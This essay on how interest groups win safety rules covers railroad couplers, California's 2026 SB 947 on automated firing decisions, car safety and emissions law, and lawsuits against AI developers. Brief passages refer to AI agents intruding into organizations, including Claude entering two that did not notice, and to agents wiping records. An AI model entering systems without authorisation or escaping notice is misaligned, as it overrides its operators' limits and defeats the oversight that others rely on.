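In the 1880s, a brakeman joined two freight cars by standing between them as they came together, guiding an iron link into a socket and dropping a pin through it. If he mistimed it, he could lose a hand or be crushed. In the year to June 1893, coupling cars killed more than 400 American railroad workers and injured about 11,000.

These men's unions, called brotherhoods, had begun largely as mutual insurance societies because commercial insurers refused to cover brakemen or charged them high premiums. Every death therefore cost the other members money. The brotherhoods campaigned alongside Lorenzo Coffin, a former Iowa railroad commissioner, and in March 1893 Congress passed the Railroad Safety Appliance Act. It required couplers that locked automatically when cars met and brakes the engineer could apply from the locomotive.

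The railroads obtained extra time and did not have to comply fully until August 1900. By 1902, coupling injuries had fallen to between 2,000 and 3,000 a year, although the workforce had grown by about a third. Some railroads had started fitting automatic couplers before the law, so the law does not explain the whole decline. The brakes also protected passengers, who had no union to represent them.

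The act worked by taking the brakeman out from between the cars, whereas California's unions wanted to put a person back into firing decisions.

### The 2025 veto

State Senator Jerry McNerney's first attempt was SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have restricted employers' use of automated decision systems, software that produces a score, classification or recommendation about people. Before the bill reached the governor, lawmakers removed provisions that would have let workers appeal a decision, correct errors in their data and sue, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

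Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he accepted that unregulated systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed limiting the use of customer ratings, which he considered useful for rewarding good employees. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) adds that he thought forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency "partially covered" the problem.

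### How the unions changed the governor's mind

Newsom was widely expected to run for president in 2028, which gave the unions leverage. In February 2026, labor leaders from Nevada and other states with early Democratic primaries told him that their support depended on his being tougher on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). Public opinion was also on their side. San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI* cites a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted protective rules even if those slowed innovation.

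McNerney's second bill, SB 947, was also narrower than the first. It dropped the limit on customer ratings and no longer required employers to tell workers and job applicants in advance that they used such a system. Its sponsors were the federation and the Teamsters, a union whose members include many truck and delivery drivers.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, which included TechNet, Uber, Lyft, hospitals, farmers, restaurants and many local governments. The chamber argued that the bill would regulate low-risk uses and expose small employers to expensive lawsuits. Its stronger argument, described in Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI’s effect on employment in California*, was about safety. It warned that an online marketplace might have to keep a fraudulent seller while a person checked the evidence. Public employers complained that nobody had shown them a case of a government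 agency misusing such a system.

Supporters cited a survey by the résumé website ResumeBuilder in which 60 percent of managers used AI for important decisions about staff. A fifth of those managers sometimes let it decide alone. That would be about 12 percent of all managers, though a commercial website's survey is weak evidence for the figure.

It is unclear how much each side spent on the bill. In a press release from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions, referred to "millions of dollars spent to defeat" the labor bills but gave no breakdown. Wu (2025) reports in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* that technology companies spent at least $2.5 million on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025. That figure covers all their lobbying there, including a successful fight against rules on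 data centers.

The Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14 on August 30, 2026, and the Senate gave it final approval the next day, 28 to 10. Newsom signed it on September 30. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, counts seven union victories out of nine AI bills. Newsom vetoed the other two, which concerned health care workers. The threat over 2028 can't explain his signature by itself, because his objections to the bill had been partly met. But few other groups in this field could have made such a threat.

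### What the law requires

Suppose a warehouse uses an AI agent that tracks how fast each employee works, scores them every week and drafts dismissal letters for the slowest. Once the California law takes effect on July 1, 2027, the warehouse may not rely solely on the agent to discipline or dismiss anyone, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

An employer that relies "primarily" on the agent must have a person corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews, interviews with witnesses or the data from which the agent produced its score. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

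The employer must then give the employee a separate written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision, and naming someone to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used, and the employer may not retaliate. The law also forbids employers from using a system to infer characteristics such as race or disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it.

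The law does not define "primarily," and an employer could say that the score was only one factor among several. The law partly guards against this. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But an employee who never received a notice may not know that a system was involved.

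California employers can also generally dismiss a nonunion worker without giving a reason. If a warehouse's reviewer rejects the agent's score, the warehouse must not use the score, but it can still dismiss the worker. Union members have more protection because their contracts usually require good cause for a dismissal and provide a way to challenge it. The law also allows a union contract to waive the law's rules if the contract includes its own protection from management by algorithm.

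### Enforcement and the final amendments

The state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors may enforce the law. The penalty is $500 per violation. The 1893 act fined railroads $100 per violation, or roughly $3,500 in today's money.

A careful review that takes a manager five hours at $60 an hour costs $300. An employer that skips it and has a one in ten chance of getting caught faces an expected penalty of $50. Prosecutors can also ask a court for punitive damages and legal fees, so a large employer that ignored the law could lose much more. Most employers probably want to obey the law anyway, but the penalty gives the others little reason to do more than a token check.

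McNerney's office says the law creates no private right of action, so an injured worker can't sue under it. Earlier drafts, included in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), did allow such suits. The final amendments also made enforcement by the commissioner optional rather than mandatory. Courts may still have to decide whether workers can seek the $500 penalty through an older California statute that lets employees sue on the state's behalf over some labor violations.

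Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026) reports that the bill lost an appeals process and its coverage of contractors. Dropping contractors suited Uber and Lyft, whose drivers are mostly contractors and can lose their income when an app closes their account. McNerney had said such workers probably needed the most protection. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, said after the signing that it "should be a stronger bill".

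The table below compares the June draft, the signed law and a European law that covers the drivers California left out.

| | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed | EU Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Employees and contractors | Employees | People who work through digital platforms, including the self-employed |
| **Human role** | An independent investigation if the employer relies primarily on the system | Corroboration, which may use the system's own data | A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account |
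| **What the worker can obtain** | A copy of the last 12 months of data | A description of the data | Written reasons and a review |
| **Predictions** | None about behavior, for use in employment decisions | None used to punish workers for exercising legal rights | None about the exercise of fundamental rights, such as joining a union |

Newsom signed several companion laws. They require employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and the monitoring of workers' emotions or brain data, keep licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions, and prevent state universities and public schools from replacing teachers with AI. According to the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), the emotion-monitoring bill passed with a right for employees to sue, so the legislature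 was willing to grant that right in a narrower law.

In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center calls the package a "breakthrough moment" because employers previously had almost no rules to follow. Her description seems fair, even though the rule on firing is weak.

### New Jersey and Europe

Unions in other states hope to copy California. On September 24, 2026, the New Jersey State AFL-CIO began a campaign for the FAIR Act, a bill that goes further than California's law in several respects. According to the campaign's website, FAIR Act NJ (2026), the bill would provide for audits of workplace AI, limits on productivity quotas and a way for workers and unions to challenge automated decisions. The bill would also make people responsible for hiring as well as firing, and public employees whose jobs AI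 threatens would get retraining.

However, unions do not all want the same things from AI. *Trenton Tackles AI in the Workplace as AFL-CIO Launches FAIR Act Campaign* (Pizarro, 2026) describes New Jersey politicians trying to protect jobs from AI without angering the construction unions, whose members build data centers.

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024 and gave member states until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. Its rules on human reviewers are much more detailed than those in SB 947. Reviewers must have the training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. A worker who asks for a review must get a reply within two weeks. Platforms must also assess the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

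An earlier Dutch case shows why lawmakers might want such detail. Uber had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said its staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. A British union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, backed the drivers.

### Whether human review catches mistakes

People who check a computer's work tend to trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with reliable gauges. Some also had a computer that alerted them to problems but occasionally missed one. On the problems it missed, students with the computer responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges.

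Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but even experts still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct rating only about 20 percent of the time, and the most experienced about 46 percent.

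A manager who reviews a dismissal may know the employee, but may also have many other cases to review and a boss who bought the system to save time. Ben Green examined 41 government policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that a nominal human check can make a bad system look acceptable while shifting the blame to the person who signed off.

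*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides evidence on the other side, from a study of staff on a child-abuse hotline. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score, and the staff were more likely to override the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had other information about each family, including what the caller had told them, and were free to override the scores.

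The final version of SB 947 lets the reviewer work from the system's own data, so a review may repeat the system's mistakes. In one case described by the Assembly committee, cameras in delivery vans penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses. A reviewer who watched the video would see the mistake, while one who only checked that the log recorded the violations would confirm it. Either review might well count as corroboration. The independent investigation in the June draft would have been more likely to catch the error.

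SB 947 does little to protect jobs directly. An employer can still replace a whole department with agents, as long as it gives any notice layoff laws require. The laws on teachers protect jobs whether or not a human teaches better. Gonzalez told Capitol Weekly that the federation looks for professions in which replacing people would be inappropriate. A union can sincerely hold that view and also benefit from it, which makes it both the bootlegger and the Baptist in Yandle's story.

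### Agents that harm people outside work

Some of the unions' demands also protect people outside the unions. The California Nurses Association sponsored the law on clinical decisions, which may protect patients from an agent's bad advice, and the Communications Workers of America sponsored a law that lets customers reach a human within 15 minutes. The Teamsters have backed bills to keep human drivers in driverless trucks. Each of these safeguards also provides work for union members. None of these measures would have kept an AI developer's agents out of Hugging Face.

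A few unions have taken positions on AI that go beyond their members' jobs. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, supported SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on the most expensive AI models. In September 2026, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, warned that fears of rogue AI agents dominating or even extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* reports that she called on policymakers to act. Her union also cooperates with the industry, and in 2025 it accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in using AI.

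Olson's arithmetic suggests why a union that issues a statement may not go on to pay for a campaign, which costs much more. The teachers' union has about 1.8 million members, roughly one American in 190. If it paid for a campaign for a national law against dangerous agents, and its members were at no more risk than other Americans, the law's total benefit to the country would have to exceed 190 times the campaign's cost before the members came out ahead. For SB 947 the figure was about eight, because the federation's members make up about an eighth of California's employees.

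A danger on the scale Weingarten described would easily justify the expense if her members believed in it enough to put it ahead of pay and job security. Most Americans do not seem to rank the risks that way. Lost Coast Outpost cites a Pew Research poll from August 2026, after the first intrusions had become public, in which people still gave job losses as their main reason for worrying about AI.

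## Car safety and car emissions: rules won without organized drivers

In the 1960s, nobody collected dues from American drivers to campaign for safer cars. Drivers were a latent group in Olson's sense, tens of millions of people who each ran a small risk. Yet Congress imposed safety rules on carmakers in 1966 and strict limits on exhaust in 1970, and no senator voted against either law.

### General Motors and Ralph Nader

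Crashes killed nearly 40,000 Americans a year in the late 1950s, and President Lyndon Johnson expected 50,000 deaths in 1966. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) recounts that carmakers had long supported better roads and driver training while building bigger and faster cars. Ford advertised a model's safety features in 1956, but the car sold poorly, and the industry decided that safety didn't attract buyers.

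Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked this approach in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. He argued that drivers will always make mistakes, so cars should protect people when they do. In a crash, the car hits something, and then the occupants hit the inside of the car. A seat belt or a padded dashboard reduces injuries from the second impact, whoever caused the crash.

Nader's best-known target was the Corvair, a General Motors (GM) car whose rear wheels could lose their grip in a turn. His book opens with a woman who lost an arm when her Corvair overturned. Readers could connect an injury to a particular person, model and company. The Corvair example was weaker than the general argument, because federal tests in 1972 found that the car handled about as well as similar cars.

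GM's response did more for Nader's cause than the book had. The company hired private detectives through a lawyer, and they questioned Nader's friends and relatives about his private life. Two men followed Nader into a Senate office building in February 1966, the day after he testified to a Senate subcommittee on road safety. The subcommittee's chief counsel told its chairman, Abraham Ribicoff, that he thought the incident would get a strong safety bill passed. GM admitted on March 9 that it had investigated Nader, and its president apologized at a televised hearing on March 22.

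The Senate passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act by 76 votes to 0 in June, and the House approved the final version by 365 to 0. The law required the government to set practicable and objective safety standards for new cars.

Some law would probably have passed even without the scandal. Johnson had proposed one a week before GM's admission, and Ribicoff's subcommittee held 11 hearings and questioned 46 witnesses, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). But the University of Delaware Library notes that the final act was much stricter than Johnson's bill. The scandal probably did more to strengthen the law than to bring it about. Nader and Ribicoff both fit Wilson's description of a policy entrepreneur.

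### The fight over airbags

The government's first rule on protecting car occupants, issued in 1967, required seat belts. Few people wore them, so the Department of Transportation turned to "passive restraints", which work without any effort by the occupant. These included the airbag and the automatic seat belt, which is attached to the door and wraps around the occupant as the door closes.

Justice Byron White (1983) counted about 60 official notices in the dispute that followed, in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*. In 1972 the department ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints for everyone in the front seat by August 1975. Until then, they could use ordinary belts with an interlock that kept the car from starting until the occupants buckled up. Most carmakers chose the interlock, drivers hated it, and Congress banned it in 1974. A transportation secretary suspended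 the passive restraint rule in 1976 because he expected the public to resist it. His successor restored it in 1977, and the Reagan administration canceled it in 1981.

Carmakers had opposed such rules throughout. Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* quotes Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, telling President Nixon in a secretly taped meeting that shoulder harnesses and headrests were "complete wastes of money". The government's official reason for canceling the rule was how carmakers planned to comply with it. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars instead, and owners could permanently detach most of these belts. NHTSA concluded that a rule costing about $1 billion might save few lives.

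State Farm, the largest American car insurer, and an association of other insurers sued to keep the rule. In June 1983 the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had not justified its decision. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags, and five also rejected its reasoning on automatic belts.

The insurers benefited from defending an existing rule. The 1966 act let courts review orders that revoked a safety standard, and the Court held that an agency withdrawing a rule must explain itself more fully than one that never made one. The insurers would have found it much harder to force the government to write the rule.

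According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the replacement rule phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed qualifying laws requiring seat belt use, so carmakers helped pay for a campaign for such laws. State Farm challenged this rule too, but Judge Kenneth Starr ruled against the company in 1986 in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company*. Too few states passed qualifying laws, so the rule stayed in force. In 1991 Congress went further and required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

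### Why the insurers sued

Car insurers pay when their customers are hurt or hurt someone else. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. If each serious injury cost insurers $5,000, preventing 100,000 of them would save the industry $500 million a year, and an insurer with 15 percent of the market would save $75 million. A lawsuit that cost $2 million and had a one in ten chance of success would then have an expected benefit to that insurer of $7.5 million in the first year alone. One large insurer could therefore afford to sue alone, as Olson's theory predicts for a group with a few big members.

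Competition would eventually have lowered premiums as claims fell, so insurers could not have kept the whole saving. But premiums take time to adjust, and state regulators can hold back increases when claims rise.

State Farm could not realistically shed the risk, because many states required drivers to carry insurance for injuries to other people, and few customers would have wanted a car policy that excluded crashes. Requiring airbags as a condition of coverage would not have worked well either, because State Farm's contracts were with drivers, who couldn't add an airbag to a car built without one. GM had offered airbags on some models in the mid-1970s but sold only about 10,000 of those cars, while a federal rule would bind every carmaker.

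Insurers had not always pressed for safer cars. Nader accused them of having known about unsafe designs for years and of accepting confidential payments from carmakers to cover some claims. If so, they had been recovering part of their losses while the cars stayed the same. By the time of the airbag dispute, they had more expertise. William Haddon, a physician and the first head of the federal safety program, left in 1969 to run the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers.

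### How many deaths the rules prevented

NHTSA forecast in 1980 that automatic protection in every car would save about 9,000 lives a year. It later estimated that frontal airbags saved fewer, about 2,800 in 2017 and about 50,000 in total between 1987 and 2017. Early airbags also killed more than 290 people, many of them children, before carmakers made them less forceful.

The forecast was too high partly because more people began to wear seat belts, which reduce the number of deaths that airbags can prevent. About one in seven Americans wore a belt in 1983, compared with about nine in ten by 2017. NHTSA estimates that belts saved about 15,000 lives in 2017. The belt laws that carmakers promoted to escape the airbag rule may therefore have saved more lives than the airbags did.

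NHTSA estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies together had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960. That total includes features that carmakers added voluntarily, so the 1966 act doesn't account for all of it. Deaths per mile fell by about half between 1966 and 1982, but they had also been falling, with interruptions, for decades before the act.

Peltzman, who published his model of regulation a year later, argued in a 1975 paper that car safety rules had not reduced deaths. In his view, drivers who felt safer took more risks, and the extra pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect, which would mean the rules still saved many lives overall.

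### Why carmakers accepted federal emissions rules

A driver who pays for a cleaner engine still breathes everyone else's exhaust. The historian Ann Johnson, in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, reports that the president of the American automotive engineers' society made this case for regulation in 1970, writing that individual buyers would not pay more for cleaner cars. Doctors could also rarely attribute a particular patient's death to exhaust, so it had no identifiable victims.

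Emissions regulation began in California, where smog had been a serious problem in Los Angeles since the 1940s. Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act* explains that the state's rules later became the basis of the federal ones. The Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act of 1965 authorized federal emissions standards for new cars, and the Air Quality Act of 1967 barred every state except California from setting its own.

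Environmental groups still had little influence in Washington when Congress passed these laws. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian offered an explanation in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985). Carmakers preferred no rules, but by the mid-1960s California had emissions standards and other states, including New York, were considering them. Carmakers decided that one federal standard would be better than many state ones, and stopped opposing a federal law.

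Suppose a carmaker sells 4 million cars a year. Meeting an emissions standard costs $20 per car, and each version made for a single state costs another $30 million a year to design, test and stock. The table shows the annual cost if California accounts for 10 percent of sales and each other state with a standard accounts for 5 percent.

| Rules in force | Cost of equipment | Cost of special versions | Total |
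|---|---|---|---|
| California only | $8 million | $30 million | $38 million |
| California and one other state | $12 million | $60 million | $72 million |
| California and four other states | $24 million | $150 million | $174 million |
| One federal standard | $80 million | None | $80 million |
| One federal standard, with a separate one for California | $80 million | $30 million | $110 million |

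While only California has a standard, the carmaker should fight any federal law, because it would more than double the company's costs. But if five states had different standards, a federal law would save it $94 million a year. A carmaker that expects states to set their own standards has the same reason to seek a federal law before they do. DeShazo's *Timing and form of federal regulation* calls this "defensive preemption." AI developers who want a single federal law make a similar argument today.

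### California's exemption

Carmakers did not want an exemption for California and complained about the difficulty of meeting different standards in different markets, according to *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*. In 1967 a House committee removed the exemption from the bill, with support from John Dingell, a Michigan congressman close to the industry. The full House restored it by a large majority. Governor Ronald Reagan praised the state's "united front", according to Stanford University.

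The law covered any state that had adopted standards for more than crankcase fumes before March 30, 1966. California was the only one, though the law did not name it. According to a federal appeals court in *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (OpenJurist), California's standards had to be stricter than the federal ones and necessary to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", and the state had to obtain a federal waiver before enforcing them.

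Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. By 2019 about a dozen states had copied them, and with California they made up about a third of the American car market, according to Stanford University. Many carmakers then found it easier to build every car to the stricter standard. But California's exemption depends on politics in Washington. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions canceling several of the state's recent waivers, and California sued.

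### How Nixon and Muskie outbid each other

The laws of 1965 and 1967 gave carmakers fairly weak federal standards. But once Washington had the power to regulate exhaust, it could use that power much more aggressively, as it did in 1970.

President Nixon expected to run for reelection against Senator Edmund Muskie, who had led the Senate's work on pollution since 1963. *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, by Daniels, Follett and Davis, describes how public concern grew after a large oil spill off Santa Barbara in 1969. Nixon had little enthusiasm for the issue and told an aide not to try to "out-clean" Muskie, but in February 1970 he sent Congress a 37-point environmental plan that included national air quality standards. In May, Nader's associates published a report attacking Muskie as too soft on polluters.

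Elliott, Ackerman and Millian called the result a "politicians' dilemma", after the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. If both men had proposed moderate laws, they would have shared the credit without putting the car industry at much risk. But each could win votes by proposing a stricter law than his rival's, and neither could risk being outdone. They ended up sharing the credit for a tougher law than either had wanted.

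The 1970 act required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90 percent by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by a similar amount by 1976. Muskie had language about technical feasibility removed, so carmakers had to meet standards that existing equipment could not meet. The Senate passed its bill unanimously (Manheim 2020, *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*). Congress and regulators later postponed the deadlines several times, and carmakers reached the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide targets only in the early 1980s.

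Carmakers faced another scandal in 1969, when the Justice Department sued the four largest of them and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls. According to the Pop History Dig, the "smog conspiracy" suit made front pages across the country. The government settled it that September without a trial. The episode probably made it harder for carmakers to persuade Congress that they were already doing their best.

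### What historians dispute

Some historians give less weight to the events of 1970. Christopher Ahlers argued in 2015 that the Clean Air Act grew gradually out of federal laws passed since 1955. Cronon points out in *Lecture #21* that many environmental laws came before the surge in public concern of 1969 and 1970. Their account fits the claim that carmakers had their own reasons to accept the early laws. Unlike the rivalry between Nixon and Muskie, it doesn't explain why the 1970 act was so much stricter than the one passed three years earlier.

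Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, proposes a different commercial motive. He argues that industrial states were already cleaning up their air and wanted Congress to impose the same costs on less developed states that were competing for their factories. Andreen (2012) found that state and local efforts before 1970 were patchy and mostly ineffective, which undermines Johnston's premise that industrial states were already cleaning up. This finding weakens the theory about carmakers less, because they only had to fear that states would adopt different rules, even ineffective ones. Johnston's theory also fits factories better than cars, since a carmaker has to meet the standard wherever it sells, regardless of where it builds.

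Other scholars doubt that the law needs an explanation based on self-interest. Daniel Farber described the period as a "republican moment", when many citizens joined in politics and argued about the common good. Schroeder, in *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment*, replies that self-interest may be enough, because large groups have votes even when they have no organization. He uses a standard formula for the reward from voting:

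R = pb − c + d

Here b is what the voter gains if the preferred candidate wins, p is the chance that one vote decides the election, c is the cost of voting, and d is the satisfaction of taking part. For a single voter, pb is close to zero, but c is also small, so a little satisfaction is enough to make voting worthwhile. Someone who would never pay for a lobbyist may therefore still vote for a candidate who promises clean air.

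Polling suggests that such voters existed. In a survey for the White House in May 1971, 79 percent of respondents called air and water pollution a very important issue. The survey came after the act, so it can't show what moved Congress. Schroeder admits that his account does not explain why industry failed to block the law.

Daniels and colleagues add that much of the act took shape in closed meetings of Muskie's subcommittee. Muskie had concluded from the weak results of the 1967 law that standards needed firm deadlines. The election gave him an opportunity to pass a strong law, but his experience with the 1967 law did more to shape what the new one contained. Staff members later recalled that lobbyists had little influence in those meetings, but they had helped write the law and had reason to remember it that way.

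The weakness of environmental groups may even have made the law stricter. Schroeder reports an argument by Elliott and colleagues that no group yet had enough standing to endorse a moderate compromise, so a politician who accepted one would have had nobody to vouch for him.

### What each route to regulation required

GM's treatment of Nader caused outrage partly because Americans already knew that cars killed people. Police and coroners had counted road deaths for decades, and the victims were identifiable people with families. Smog had no identifiable victims, but millions of people could see and smell it. Harm by AI agents has so far been less visible. Nobody keeps an official count of it, and two of the organizations that Claude entered in 2026 had not noticed.

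Politicians competed for credit because voters were paying attention and a rival could promise more. Schroeder cites a model by Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger in which interest groups with money but no votes can't change policy if voters are well informed. Voters who don't know that a policy affects them lack that protection. Most voters would find it hard to judge a rule that made agent developers seal off their tests, so a politician could propose a weak one and still claim credit.

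Car insurers joined the fight over airbags because they paid for injuries, could measure them and couldn't easily exclude them from coverage. The 1966 act also gave them a way to challenge the government in court. No insurer had a comparable reason to fight for emissions rules, since none could trace a claim for lung disease to exhaust. Insurers of businesses that use AI agents can often exclude the losses, so they have less reason to demand a rule than car insurers such as State Farm had.

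Carmakers sought a federal law only when they expected several states to regulate them differently. Their wish for uniformity made a federal law easier to pass, but not stricter. In 1967 they got a single standard for 49 states, which became strict in 1970 only because of public anger and a presidential rivalry.

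## Plaintiffs' lawyers and the right to sue AI developers

The woman whose injury opens Nader's book had sued General Motors, and the company paid her $70,000 to settle. By late 1965, drivers and their families had filed more than a hundred suits over the Corvair, and Nader drew on them for evidence. Few of these people could have paid a lawyer by the hour to sue a carmaker. Most American injury lawyers instead work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client wins, typically about a third. The lawyer usually advances the costs of the case and earns nothing if it fails.

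Contingency fees partly solve Olson's collective action problem. A lawyer needs only one client with a large enough claim, not an organized group of victims, and if the lawsuit makes a company more careful, other people benefit without paying. But lawyers who depend on these fees have to choose cases that will pay, so many real harms never reach court.

### Which cases are worth taking

Let p be the chance of winning, D the damages, f the lawyer's share and C the cost of the case, including the lawyer's own time. The lawyer takes the case if

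p × D × f > C

The table applies this to three accidents, using invented figures and a fee of one third.

| Accident | Damages | Chance of winning | Expected fee | Cost of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wastes a shopper's money | $2,000 | 60% | $400 | $10,000 |
| An agent wipes a company's records | $5 million | 20% | $333,000 | $750,000 |
| An agent's error kills a patient | $10 million | 30% | $1 million | $750,000 |

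Only the patient's family finds a lawyer, though the shopper could go to small claims court without one. If the agent had made the same mistake with 10,000 shoppers, a lawyer could combine their claims into a class action worth $20 million. With a 30 percent chance of winning and a fee of 25 percent of the award, the lawyer could expect $1.5 million on average, enough to justify spending $1 million on the case.

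The company could pay its lawyers by the hour and keep the whole award. A 20 percent chance of $5 million is worth $1 million, which is more than the $750,000 the case would cost, but many companies would not risk that much on those odds. If the contract with the agent's vendor caps damages at $120,000, suing the vendor would cost more than the company could recover.

In this example, legal obstacles make the company's chance of winning low. If a new law raised that chance to 50 percent, the expected fee would be $833,000 and a contingency lawyer would take the case. Trial lawyers therefore have a direct financial interest in the rules about who can sue.

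### Four legal obstacles

American courts generally don't let people sue a stranger for negligence over a purely financial loss. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out for months and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income, because the leak had not injured anyone there or damaged their property. The court worried that liability for every indirect financial effect of an accident would have no clear limit. A shop that loses a day's sales because someone's agent overloaded its website could face the same objection. The outcome is less clear when an agent deletes files, since courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

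Customers face a different obstacle, because many consumer contracts require them to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a couple who objected to paying about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. A clause like this would break the $20 million class action into 10,000 claims of $2,000. Lawyers have sometimes responded by filing thousands of arbitrations at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate about 5,000 couriers' claims, which meant paying about $9.5 million in fees. Arbitration clauses normally don't bind outsiders, who never agreed to them.

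Anyone who sues must also prove what caused the harm. If an agent wipes a database, the developer can blame the deployer for giving it too many permissions, and the deployer can blame the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden when only a few laboratories hold the evidence about design and testing. The burden is heavy but not impossible, since a court can order a developer to hand over its records. To get that far, the plaintiff has to persuade a judge that the claim is plausible, and must then pay experts to interpret the records.

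A plaintiff can avoid proving negligence by showing that a defective product caused the harm, but courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that a tool used to decide which defendants to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. A mother had sued its maker after a released man was accused of killing her son. More recent rulings have favored plaintiffs. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge allowed a product claim to proceed against a chatbot's developer after a teenager's suicide. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided the question.

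### What the trial lawyers' association lobbies for

The American Association for Justice (AAJ) represents plaintiffs' lawyers in Washington. Like a union, it already has dues and a permanent staff.

In *From driverless cars to pesticide immunity* (Lipsen, 2026), the association's chief executive describes its work this year. On AI, its main concern was preserving access to the courts. It supported three bills to protect children online, which a Senate committee passed on August 5 with language that preserves most families' right to sue and leaves stronger state laws in place. It also opposed a Federal Trade Commission statement in favor of national AI "guardrails", because these could stop states from providing remedies for harm. Lipsen mentions no demand for safeguards on agents, such as approval steps or logs.

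The association has taken more interest in safeguards for driverless cars. In June it opposed a government proposal to collect less information about crashes involving automated driving systems, and in July it opposed a rule that would let driverless vehicles operate without manual brakes. Both positions could protect the public, and crash reports are also useful evidence in lawsuits.

### The fight over driverless cars

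This dispute goes back to 2017, when the House passed a bill that would eventually have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 driverless cars a year without meeting every existing safety standard. The Teamsters wanted trucks left out, and Congress limited the legislation to vehicles of 10,000 pounds or less. The trial lawyers objected that the Senate's version would still let companies force injured passengers into arbitration. The Senate never voted on its version, and the legislation died at the end of 2018. Safety groups and several Democratic senators had their own objections, so its failure can't be attributed to the lawyers alone. House Republicans revived the idea in 2026 with a limit of 90,000 vehicles.

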